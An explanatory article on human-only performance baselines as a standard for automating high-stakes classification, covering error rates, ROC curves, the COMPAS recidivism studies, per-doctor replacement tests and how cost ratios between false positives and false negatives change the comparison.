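# Human-only baselines as a bar for automating high-stakes classification

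## What a human-only baseline is and why it is used as a bar

A human-only baseline is the measured performance of people who make a set of decisions without help from a machine. Under the human-only bar, an organisation may hand those decisions over to a machine once the machine matches or beats the baseline. The rule appears in translation, medicine and driving. It is especially important in high-stakes classification, where somebody must sort people by what they will probably do, and a person can lose liberty or money if the prediction is wrong. For example, a judge at a bail hearing must predict whether the defendant will reoffend after release, and a loan officer whether an applicant will default.

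The news agency Reuters has committed to using AI tools in news production only if their average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task. Its executive editor, Simon Robinson, described the policy at an Oxford round table, as Kahn (2025) reported in a Fortune newsletter, *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*. Reuters has begun to translate stories by machine on this basis. Kahn says most companies use the same standard, but he gives no count.

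Content moderation is closer to bail and credit, since a moderator sorts posts by whether they break the rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes tests that compare a system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Meta deploys the system only after it consistently outperforms the company's current methods. Those methods already combine people with older software, so the baseline is not purely human.

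In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of those principles, proposes to set the standard at exactly that level.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

A binary classifier, whether a person or a program, puts each case into one of two classes. Here the "positive" class is the bad outcome, so to predict "positive" is to predict that the defendant will reoffend or the borrower will default. Each decision has one of four results. The table shows them for 1,000 imaginary defendants and a machine whose positive predictions lead to detention.

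| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine detains | 210 true positives | 140 false positives | 350 |
| Machine releases | 90 false negatives | 560 true negatives | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 770 out of 1,000, or 77%. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the bad outcome would occur, here 30%. Accuracy means little without the base rate, because a court that released everybody would be right about 700 defendants, and so 70% accurate, without preventing any crimes. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

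Two rates measure the two kinds of mistake separately. The true positive rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of reoffenders the machine detains: 210 of 300, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless defendants it detains: 140 of 700, or 20%. If the same machine moved to a court with a base rate of 10% and kept both rates, its accuracy would rise slightly, to 79%, but only 28% of the people it detained would have reoffended, compared with 60% in the first court.

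Most classifiers produce a score, and the organisation chooses the cutoff above which a score counts as positive. Suppose the machine in the table would detain 150 of the 300 reoffenders and 70 of the 700 others at a stricter cutoff, and 255 and 280 at a looser one. From strictest to loosest, the three cutoffs, including the original, give true positive rates of 50%, 70% and 85%, and false positive rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve is the line through these pairs of rates for all possible cutoffs. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who would not reoffend. This area is 0.5 for a coin toss and about 0.8 for the imaginary machine.

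A judge usually hands down a decision without a score, so a judge's record gives only one point to compare with the machine's whole curve. Judges who detained 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the 700 others would clearly do worse than the machine in the table, with more misses and the same number of false positives. Judges who detained 120 and 35 would be slightly more accurate than the machine, at 78.5%, but they would release 90 more people who go on to reoffend and detain 105 fewer people who would not. Which record is better depends on how bad it is to release someone who reoffends compared with detaining someone who would not, and error counts alone cannot settle that. The table also assumes we know what each detained defendant would have done if released, which no court knows.

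### Four ways to divide the work

The human-only bar compares people deciding alone with full automation, in which the machine decides every case and no person reviews it. Official definitions of automation can be a little looser. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, in *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, counts a decision as automated if there is "no substantial human involvement" in making it.

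Much of what organisations do with predictive software falls between human-only decisions and full automation. In one arrangement, a human with advice, a person decides every case after seeing the machine's score or recommendation and can override it. In another, deferral, the machine decides some cases and passes the others to a person. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for organisations, includes both "AI assists, human decides" and "AI executes, human supervises". The first is a human with advice. The second could be deferral or full automation, depending on whether the supervisor really looks at cases before the decision takes effect.

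Comparing people alone with a machine alone does not show how well they would perform together. In *Position*, a paper in favour of testing human–AI teams, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) cite mixed evidence on how such teams perform. In one experiment on appraising medical evidence, people working with software were 89 to 96% accurate, better than either alone. Other research found that making a model as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it hard to anticipate when a very complex model will fail.

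There is a similar gap when a machine defers cases to people. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents for business use, points out that the share of cases deferred does not show what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a machine decides 800 of 1,000 cases, gets 90% of those right and defers the 200 hardest. Overall accuracy is 88% if people get 80% of the hard cases right, and 84% if they get 60% right. A human-only baseline usually records people's average accuracy over all 1,000 cases, which would not show which result to expect.

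### Necessary, sufficient, or one piece of evidence

Passing the bar may be necessary but not sufficient for deployment. The Reuters commitment has this form, because "unless" excludes tools that fall short without guaranteeing that those that pass will be used. Meta's policy has the same form. The company also evaluates its models for fairness, monitors them after deployment and reserves the most complex, high-impact decisions for people, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

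A bolder reading treats passing the bar as sufficient for automation. Few organisations put this in writing, but research habits lean towards it. Kulveit and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system on its own beats a human baseline. The oil company BP got such a result and hesitated. According to Kahn, BP gave a language model the exam that its safety engineers must pass, and the model scored 92%, above the human average. The remaining 8% troubled the team because its experts could not tell why the model had missed those questions or how often people would have missed them, and a single mistake in safety engineering can be catastrophic.

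People who are held responsible for a machine's mistakes may have their own reasons not to use it. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) give a hypothetical example in which clinicians use an AI tool to read scans for cancer. Per 1,000 patients, the tool leads them to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Missed cancers fall from 55 to 40, and false alarms also fall. If only these outcomes count, the expected benefit more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. Lehner and Yeo then add a heavy penalty for the 10 new misses, because a review will probably trace them to the tool and a lawsuit may follow. The clinic gets almost no credit for the 25 additional cancers found, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Its expected value drops to 0.15, which is lower than without the tool.

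Their real case is the robotaxi company Cruise. In September 2023, a study reported that its cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California withdrew the company's licence. This works better as an explanation of why deployers retreat than as a justification for retreating, since the patients in the example are better off with the tool.

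On the most modest reading, the comparison with a human-only baseline is one piece of evidence among several. The Ministry of Social Development sets no human-only bar. Its standard requires an assessment of accuracy before automation, along with requirements on bias, lawfulness, transparency and a human channel for appeals. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk systems but, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, does not set a metric or threshold. A developer could cite human performance to support a chosen level of accuracy, but would still have to defend the choice.

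The readings differ most when a machine fails to meet the bar. If passing is necessary, a machine slightly worse than people cannot replace them, however cheap or quick it is. If the comparison is only evidence, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the shortfall. An organisation can also apply the bar to a mixed arrangement, in which the AI handles some cases and people handle the rest, instead of to the machine alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a method for choosing the rule that divides the cases before deployment, and proves that the chosen rule will meet the human experts' quality standard with a probability the organisation sets in advance, such as 95%.

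### The case for comparing with people

The comparison is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians or statistical formulas better predicted outcomes such as staying out of jail on parole. In all of the roughly 20 studies that existed, the formula did as well as the clinician or better, even though in several the clinician had extra information. (Meehl had scored one study for the clinicians, but a statistical error had inflated its result.) *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to cases where only the clinician had interview data, and still found no advantage for the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the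 research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16%. The two were roughly level in the rest, which was more than a third of the studies. This record gives good reason to expect a formula to do at least as well as people, but a court or bank still needs to measure whether it does.

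The psychologist Michael Inzlicht draws on this tradition in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a reply to *AI Snake Oil*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject predictive AI. He argues that somebody has to decide who gets parole or an intensive-care bed, and that deciding well requires a prediction. Rejecting a flawed model therefore leaves the prediction to people, who are also flawed and whose biases are harder to find and fix. His example is a healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Researchers found the fault and largely removed the bias by reformulating the algorithm.

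The case for a human-only baseline depends heavily on whether human and machine predictions are the only options. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another, a lottery after an initial selection. Inzlicht grants that a lottery can make sense where nobody can predict much, as perhaps with research grants, but thinks it arbitrary where people differ in ways that show up in data. If he overestimates how much the data can reveal in a given field, beating the human baseline there shows only that the machine is the better of two poor predictors.

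Another argument for the rule is that it forces people to look at real performance. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, observes that benchmarks use actual people, whereas debates about replacing people tend to compare AI with an idealised expert. He re-examined data from a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with those of physicians. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's replies good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and some were a single curt line. Few people who object to using AI have such replies in mind, though doctors answering strangers on a forum are also an easy group to beat.

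### Too low and too high

Critics who find the bar too low often point to scale. A judge who assesses risk poorly affects one courtroom, but a model with the same weakness repeats its errors in every courtroom that uses it, so a defendant cannot avoid them by getting a different judge. Average performance can also hide the most serious errors, as when Kahn imagines a system that finds anomalies in scans better than doctors do but misses more of the most aggressive cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a machine's decisions may be hard to contest, which could be a reason to demand more of it than of people.

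Some respondents to the British government called the careful and competent driver an unambitious standard, given what the technology can do. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Scale can also help, since a repair to a shared model reaches every courtroom at once. Scale is a strong reason to look for repeated errors and to keep monitoring, but it does not determine how far above human performance the bar should be.

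The opposite complaint is that the bar keeps out imperfect tools that would help. In the melanoma example of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a system that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists, but one that supplements visits to a general practitioner, or decides who sees the dermatologist first, could be useful with a lower score. This is a good objection to applying the bar to advice and deferral. It is weaker for full automation, because a machine below the baseline would add mistakes.

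Even there, delay matters as well as errors. The British consultation rejects a standard above the careful and competent driver partly because it would delay the cars' safety benefits. Inzlicht mentions Canada's asylum system, which received more than 260,000 claims in 2023 and takes about four years to decide one. Comparing the error rates of officials and a machine would not account for that wait.

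## Choosing whose performance sets the bar

The human-only bar requires a figure for human performance, and the same group of people can provide several. The baseline might be the average decision-maker, the best one, the person whose work the machine would take over, or a panel voting together. Many published comparisons instead test lay people online. A machine can meet some of these baselines and miss others, as happened in the best-known experiment on predicting reoffending.

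### COMPAS against online participants

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts use such scores in decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. COMPAS dates from 1998 and had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It collects 137 pieces of information about each person, though its maker, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that only six go into the risk score.

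In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked whether COMPAS predicts better than people with no training. They randomly selected 1,000 defendants from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica journalists had already analysed for racial bias. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and they learned after every answer whether it was right.

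The average participant was 62% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. When Dressel and Farid took the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, which was not significantly different from COMPAS. About 48% of defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 52% accurate. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions also did about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast serious doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending by algorithm.

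Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that individual participants' scores ranged from 38% to 80%. COMPAS was more accurate than the average participant, about as accurate as the panel and much less accurate than the best individual. The comparison with the best individual means little, however, because each person judged only 50 cases. If all 400 participants had the same true accuracy of 62%, about two of them would score 80% or higher by luck alone. Finding out whether the top scorers were really better would require testing them again on new cases.

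The panel's score is more reliable, since it covers all 1,000 defendants. But a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, and bail courts do not have 20 people voting on each defendant. If a single judge decides each case, the relevant baseline is the accuracy of single judges. The panel's score would matter only if the court could realistically set up a panel instead of buying software.

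Bansak also showed that two predictors with similar accuracy can differ in quality. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as the panel's probability, and compared it with probabilities from two statistical models he fitted to similar facts, though he did not test COMPAS itself. His main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.25. The panel scored 0.240, while the models scored between about 0.20 and 0.22. The participants too often nearly all agreed about defendants whose behaviour was uncertain. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid had never presented the votes as probabilities, and the difference matters much more to a court that wants to choose its own cutoff than to one that wants only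 a yes or no.

### Changing the conditions of the test

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained almost nothing except facts that predict reoffending, whereas real case files are full of irrelevant ones. The participants could also learn from 50 rounds of feedback, which judges rarely get, and they earned $1, plus $5 if they were more than 65% accurate. Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom had spent their careers on risk assessment, also doubted that the participants were lay people, because the advertisement's title, "Predicting Crime", might attract people who knew the subject and nobody had asked the participants about their backgrounds.

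Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested how much such conditions matter, using 645 new participants from Mechanical Turk. They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and counted anything above 50% as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Otherwise they began with a design close to the original, then varied the feedback, base rate and amount of information.

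Lin and colleagues varied the base rate by asking some participants about any rearrest (48% of the Florida defendants) and others about rearrest for a violent crime (11%). The table compares the accuracy of the participants, COMPAS and a simple statistical model that Lin and colleagues built.

| What participants predicted | Feedback | Participants | COMPAS | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
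| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Yes | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | No | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | Yes | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | No | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Under the original conditions, people and COMPAS again performed almost equally well. When the crime was rare and there was no feedback, people scored 29 points lower than COMPAS. They kept overestimating the risk, even though they were repeatedly told in the instructions how rare violent rearrest was. But a program that predicted no violent rearrests would also have scored 89%.

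For this reason, Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and algorithms ranked offenders by risk. They used records from two other states, which let them give some participants a short description of each offender and others a longer one with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. In one state, 9% of offenders returned to prison. Participants who saw the longer description placed 58% of these people in the riskiest half of their ranking, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% of them when ranked by an established scoring tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. The additional risk factors improved the model's ranking but hardly helped the participants.

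Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. They told Scientific American that people who predict reoffending in real life have experience that online workers lack. Lin and colleagues point out that many judges never learn what happened after their decisions, which weakens this reply. Neither experiment tested a judge, and even the longer descriptions contained only relevant facts, unlike a court file. The two studies give good evidence that whether people or tools predict better depends on the conditions, but much weaker evidence about whether a given court's judges would beat a given tool.

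Later research is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, finds that human predictions are sometimes as good as those of algorithms and sometimes worse. It also describes a comparison in which the PSA, a pretrial scoring tool, made more mistakes than judges deciding alone.

With language models, too, the result can depend on which people take the test. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant. Students in the earlier experiment had done the same, but the professional judges had let sympathy influence them.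 GPT-4o therefore matches a baseline set by the students but not one set by the judges. Whether that difference is a failing depends on whether a good judge should ever be influenced by sympathy. No later event can show who was right, whereas a prediction that someone will reoffend can be checked against whether they are rearrested.

### The averaging problem

Even when researchers test the right people, averaging their results can produce a baseline that is too low. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*. Suppose all the judges in a court are equally good at estimating risk, but some detain people at a lower risk than others do. The judges then occupy different points on the same ROC curve, with the lenient ones towards the lower left and the strict ones further to the right. The curve flattens as it rises,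 because each additional false positive brings fewer additional true positives. The average of two points on such a curve lies on the straight line between them, which runs below the curve.

For example, suppose two judges share the curve TPR = FPR^0.3, where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The lenient judge has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.50. The strict judge has a false positive rate of 0.50 and a true positive rate of 0.81. On average, they have a false positive rate of 0.30 and a true positive rate of 0.66. A machine with the same curve, and a cutoff that gives it a false positive rate of 0.30, has a true positive rate of 0.70. The machine seems to beat the average judge by four percentage points, although it is no better than either judge at telling who will reoffend.

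A machine that is slightly worse than both judges could pass too. A machine with the curve TPR = FPR^0.33 catches fewer reoffenders than the lenient judge at a false positive rate of 0.10 (0.47 against 0.50) and fewer than the strict judge at 0.50 (0.80 against 0.81). But at 0.30, its true positive rate is 0.67, just above the judges' average.

If the two judges hear equal numbers of similar cases, replacing both with the first machine would catch more reoffenders without detaining more harmless people. But this gain comes from using one cutoff for everybody, and the court could get it without a machine if the judges agreed on a cutoff. Comparing the machine with the judges' average performance therefore mixes skill at prediction with consistency.

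The problem was already familiar in medicine, although Feng and colleagues write that it seems to have gone largely unnoticed. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with clinicians used simple averages of this kind. They recommend fitting one curve through all the doctors' results, using a method that medical statisticians have long used to pool studies of diagnostic tests, and comparing that curve with the machine's.

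Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied this method to a well-known 2017 study of skin cancer, in which the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the machine's curve. When they fitted a curve to the dermatologists' individual results, the area under it was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the machine, so the dermatologists did better by this measure. They had to read the individual results off a published chart by eye, and a fitted curve depends on assumptions about its shape. Still, the reversal shows that the way human results are averaged can determine whether the humans or the machine appear to perform better.

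They also show that testing only a few people can make a result look more certain than it is. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the machine had an area under the curve of 0.77 and the radiologists 0.73. The original researchers had reported a significant advantage for the machine on another measure, but they had tested only four radiologists, and the 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' area ran from 0.66 to 0.83. Adding more X-rays would reduce the uncertainty about those four but would not show how well they represent radiologists in general.

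### Testing doctors one at a time

Feng and colleagues compare the machine with each doctor separately rather than with an average. If the point for a doctor's true-positive and false-positive rates lies below the machine's ROC curve, some cutoff lets the machine detect more true cases with fewer false alarms. The machine is then better than that doctor, however one weighs missed cases against false alarms. If the point lies above the curve, no cutoff lets the machine match both of the doctor's rates.

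Nobody knows a doctor's actual true and false positive rates. Feng and colleagues used data from free checkups that China offers to couples planning to have a baby, in which doctors recorded whether a pregnancy would be risky. In their test data, a typical doctor had about 400 diagnoses, and around 5% of births were abnormal, or about 20 per doctor. If a doctor had given a warning in 6 of those 20 cases, the measured true positive rate would be 30%, but the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The estimate of the false positive rate would be much more precise, because it would rest on the other 380 couples.

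Their main test takes account of this uncertainty in three steps:

1. Simulate a large number of true rates that the doctor might have, given the doctor's record.
2. Find the cutoff at which the machine beats as many of these simulated doctors as possible on both rates at once.
3. Let the machine take over the doctor's diagnoses, at that cutoff, if it beats at least 95% of them.

The machine replaced one doctor in the study because the best cutoff for that doctor beat 97% of the simulations. It did not replace another doctor, for whom the best cutoff beat only 32%.

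The full dataset covered more than 1.1 million couples, but Feng and colleagues tested only the 584 doctors who had each diagnosed more than 300 patients. They used 70% of these doctors' cases to build the machine and choose whom to replace, and kept the other 30% to measure the results. The machine outperformed 269 doctors, or 46.1%. When it took over their cases and the other doctors kept theirs, the overall true positive rate rose from 22.6% to 33.2%, and the false positive rate fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. Feng and colleagues report these as relative changes, an increase of 46.6% and a reduction of 10.1%. At these rates, 10,000 couples with 500 abnormal births would receive 166 correct warnings instead of 113, and about 1,760 false alarms instead of 1,960.

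These doctors set a low bar. They gave warnings to 22.6% of the couples who went on to have an abnormal birth and to 20.7% of those who did not, which is only slightly better than choosing couples at random. The data may understate the doctors' accuracy, because a warning that led a couple to get treatment and then have a healthy baby would count as a false positive.

The number of doctors replaced also depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof. Under a stricter version of the test, in which one cutoff had to beat every point in a 95% confidence region around the doctor's rates, the machine replaced only 175 of the 584 doctors (30%). Feng and colleagues then reversed the burden of proof, so that the machine took over unless there was strong evidence that the doctor was better. It replaced about 99% of the doctors, leaving only six or seven in their role, depending on the exact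 rule. A policy that says the machine must "match or beat" people doesn't specify which side has to prove its case.

The main test replaces a doctor only when the evidence against them is strong, so doctors with short records tend to stay. Doctors with more patients were more likely to be replaced, even though Feng and colleagues found no clear sign that they performed worse. A doctor who stays may be good, or may have seen too few patients for anyone to tell. Location also mattered, with the machine replacing 51% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics, which rural patients tend to use, and 40% of those who had worked only in county hospitals, which urban patients tend to use. A clinic that wanted to know whether the machine would improve on its own staff would not see this difference in a national average.

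The test depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that each doctor uses the same cutoff for every patient. Some doctors may be more cautious than others, but each must regard a missed case as equally bad for every patient. Otherwise, a fully informed person could score below the machine's curve, or even below chance, just by caring more about some mistakes than others. Feng and colleagues found no strong evidence that the more cautious doctors had higher-risk patients, which is reassuring but tests the assumption only indirectly.

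The assumption is harder to accept in other fields. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bank, where the size of a loan affects both the chance of default and the amount the bank would lose. Similarly, a judge might reasonably accept a higher risk of shoplifting than of murder. If so, a judge who seems to predict badly may instead be trying to prevent the worst crimes.

The test also assumes that doctors did not get better or worse during the study. This is plausible because they usually did not learn how the pregnancies ended. The test allows for the possibility that doctors may have private information, such as something a patient said that is not in the records. But it compares every doctor with the same machine curve, so a doctor whose patients were unusually hard to diagnose could look worse than a colleague with easier ones.

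### What a usable baseline reports

Few published baselines contain enough detail for this kind of analysis. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose AI models and found most of the comparisons untrustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and in others the people and the AI were in effect doing different tasks. A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), examined reports on 101 tests of models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had.

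These reviews cover AI benchmarks, so they cannot show how often courts or banks make the same mistakes. But the information they ask for would be just as useful there. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. For a high-stakes classification, a usable baseline should report at least:

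- who the people were, how the researchers found them, and whether they normally make the decisions that the machine would take over;
- how many people took part, and how many cases each of them decided;
- what information, time and feedback they had, and whether the machine had the same information;
- what they stood to gain or lose, including their pay and any instructions about which mistakes to avoid;
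- each person's true and false positive rates, with a margin of error that reflects both the number of cases and the number of people.

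## Weighing mistakes that differ in cost

When a machine makes fewer mistakes of one kind than people do and more of the other, somebody has to judge how bad each kind is. The simplest method measures every cost in units of one false negative. The cost ratio, r, is the cost of one false positive divided by the cost of one false negative, which gives

expected cost = false negatives + r × false positives.

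Let r be how bad a needless detention is relative to a release that leads to a new crime. If r is 0.5, two needless detentions are as bad as one such release, and if r is 2, one needless detention is as bad as two such releases.

Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants, of whom 400 would reoffend if released. Judges deciding alone and a machine deciding alone would make these mistakes:

| | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 2 |
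|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 120 | 150 | 73% | 195 | 270 | 420 |
| Machine | 60 | 200 | 74% | 160 | 260 | 460 |

The machine passes a human-only bar set by accuracy. It makes 60 fewer false negatives than the judges and 50 more false positives. If a false positive costs r times as much as a false negative, the machine and the judges break even when 50r = 60, or r = 1.2. Below this ratio the machine costs less, and above it the judges do. Researchers can calculate a break-even ratio from a real court's records, as they did after a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Comparing accuracy alone amounts to setting r at 1, so a court that does this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally costly, whether or not it means to.

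A machine has a lower total cost than a human at every cost ratio r only if it makes fewer mistakes of one kind and no more of the other. If it makes even slightly more false positives, their added cost exceeds any savings from fewer false negatives once r is large enough. If it makes more false negatives, its total cost is higher when r is close to zero. This is why Feng and colleagues, in their study of Chinese doctors, let the machine replace a doctor only if it was probably better on both false positives and false negatives.

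### The cutoff that suits the costs

The machine's 60 false negatives and 200 false positives come from one particular cutoff, which may be the wrong one for the court's costs. Suppose the machine gives a defendant a probability p of reoffending. Releasing that defendant has an expected cost of p, since a false negative costs 1. Detaining the defendant has an expected cost of r × (1 − p). Detention is therefore cheaper when p is greater than r × (1 − p), which rearranges to

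p > r / (1 + r).

The cutoff is 33% when r is 0.5, 50% when r is 1 and 67% when r is 2. The formula assumes that the machine's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of every 100 defendants with a score of 30%, about 30 would reoffend.

*The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) is a letter about forecasting whether people on probation or parole in Philadelphia would commit murder. The city's probation department had decided that a false negative was ten times as costly as a false positive, so r was 0.1 and the cutoff was 1/11, or about 9%. At that level of risk, a 1/11 chance of a cost of 10 balances a 10/11 chance of a cost of 1. The letter also explains that the ratio determines how to treat a person at the cutoff, while the number of each mistake depends on how many people have higher or lower scores and how well the scores separate those who will commit murder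 from those who won't. A ratio of ten to one therefore need not produce about ten false positives for each false negative, which is a common misreading.

A fair comparison sets the machine's cutoff to suit the costs of the two kinds of mistake. At r = 2, the mistakes of the machine in the table cost 460, against 420 for the judges, so the machine appears to fail. But suppose that at the stricter cutoff of 67% it would make 210 false negatives and 80 false positives. Its cost would fall to 370, although it would be only 71% accurate, less than the judges. A court that required the machine to be at least as accurate as the judges would therefore reject the lower-cost option.

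The judges' 120 and 150 mistakes depend on how serious they thought each kind of mistake was, and nobody knows how the numbers would change if the court asked them to be stricter or more lenient. Judges who think that r is 0.5 will do badly in a test that assumes it is 2, even if they are excellent at estimating risk. An organisation that has settled on a cost ratio should tell the people in its baseline what the ratio is before measuring their performance.

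### Comparing over a range of costs

Often nobody can settle on one ratio. Decision curve analysis, a method from medicine that *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits to Vickers and Elkin (2006), shows the comparison at many ratios at once. It uses a quantity called net benefit, which counts each true positive as a gain of 1 and each false positive as a loss of r:

net benefit = true positives − r × false positives.

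Researchers usually divide this by the number of cases and write r as t / (1 − t), where t is the cutoff. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 10% is in effect willing to accept nine false positives for each true positive. Net benefit contains the same information as expected cost. In the imaginary court, it equals 400 minus the expected cost, because every reoffender is either a true positive or a false negative.

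The method adds two simple policies to the comparison, which here are detaining everybody and releasing everybody. Releasing everybody always has a net benefit of zero. Each row of the next table uses the best of three assumed cutoffs for the machine: the two already described and a looser one with 20 false negatives and 330 false positives.

| Cost ratio r | Suitable cutoff | Detain everybody | Judges | Machine |
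|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 340 | 265 | 347 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100 | 205 | 240 |
| 1 | 50% | −200 | 130 | 140 |
| 2 | 67% | −800 | −20 | 30 |

With a choice of cutoffs, the machine does better than the judges in every row. The judges are ahead only in a narrow band, between about 1.2 and 1.3. The bottom row shows something that a human-only bar would hide. If a needless detention is twice as bad as a missed reoffender, the judges do more harm than a court that releases everybody, so beating them proves little. At r = 0.1 the judges also do worse than a court that detains everybody. (The looser cutoff illustrates the letter's point about ratios too, since it produces more than 16 false positives for each false negative.)

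Averaging over the rows of such a table reduces it to a single number. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging only over cutoffs that are plausible for the decision, such as those between 5% and 20%. It shows that the Brier score averages over every possible cutoff, including those that no doctor would use.

Even a restricted average can mislead, because it depends on which error is used as the unit. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that adding up net benefit across cutoffs assumes that a true positive is worth the same at each of them. If r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the machine at its original cutoff is ahead by 35 false negatives at the first ratio and behind by 40 at the second, so the judges are slightly better on average. Measured in false positives, the machine is ahead by 70 and behind by 20, so it is better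 on average. Both calculations are correct, but the first assumes that we are unsure how bad detention is, and the second that we are unsure how bad crime is. Comparing the machine and the judges separately at each ratio avoids the problem.

### When some misses are worse than others

So far every false negative has had the same cost, although a release may lead to a shoplifting or a murder. Suppose that 30 of the machine's 60 false negatives are violent crimes, compared with 10 of the judges' 120. At r = 0.5, with every miss costing 1, the machine costs 160 and the judges 195. If a violent miss costs 10 and the others still cost 1, the totals become:

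- machine: 30 × 10 + 30 × 1 + 200 × 0.5 = 430
- judges: 10 × 10 + 110 × 1 + 150 × 0.5 = 285

The machine misses half as many reoffenders but is still a much worse choice. The result changes if missing a violent reoffender counts as more than 2.75 times as bad as missing any other. Neither the total number of errors nor the two error rates show this.

Such a pattern probably arises because the machine predicts new crime of any kind, while judges pay special attention to violence. If so, a better machine would estimate the risks of violence and of other crime separately. With the costs above, a defendant with a 30% risk of theft and no risk of violence should be released, because the expected cost of release is 0.30 and that of detention is 0.35. A defendant with a 5% risk of violence and a 10% risk of another crime should be detained, because release would cost 0.60 and detention about 0.43.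 A machine that ranks people by total risk would put these two in the wrong order, because the second defendant is only half as likely to reoffend.

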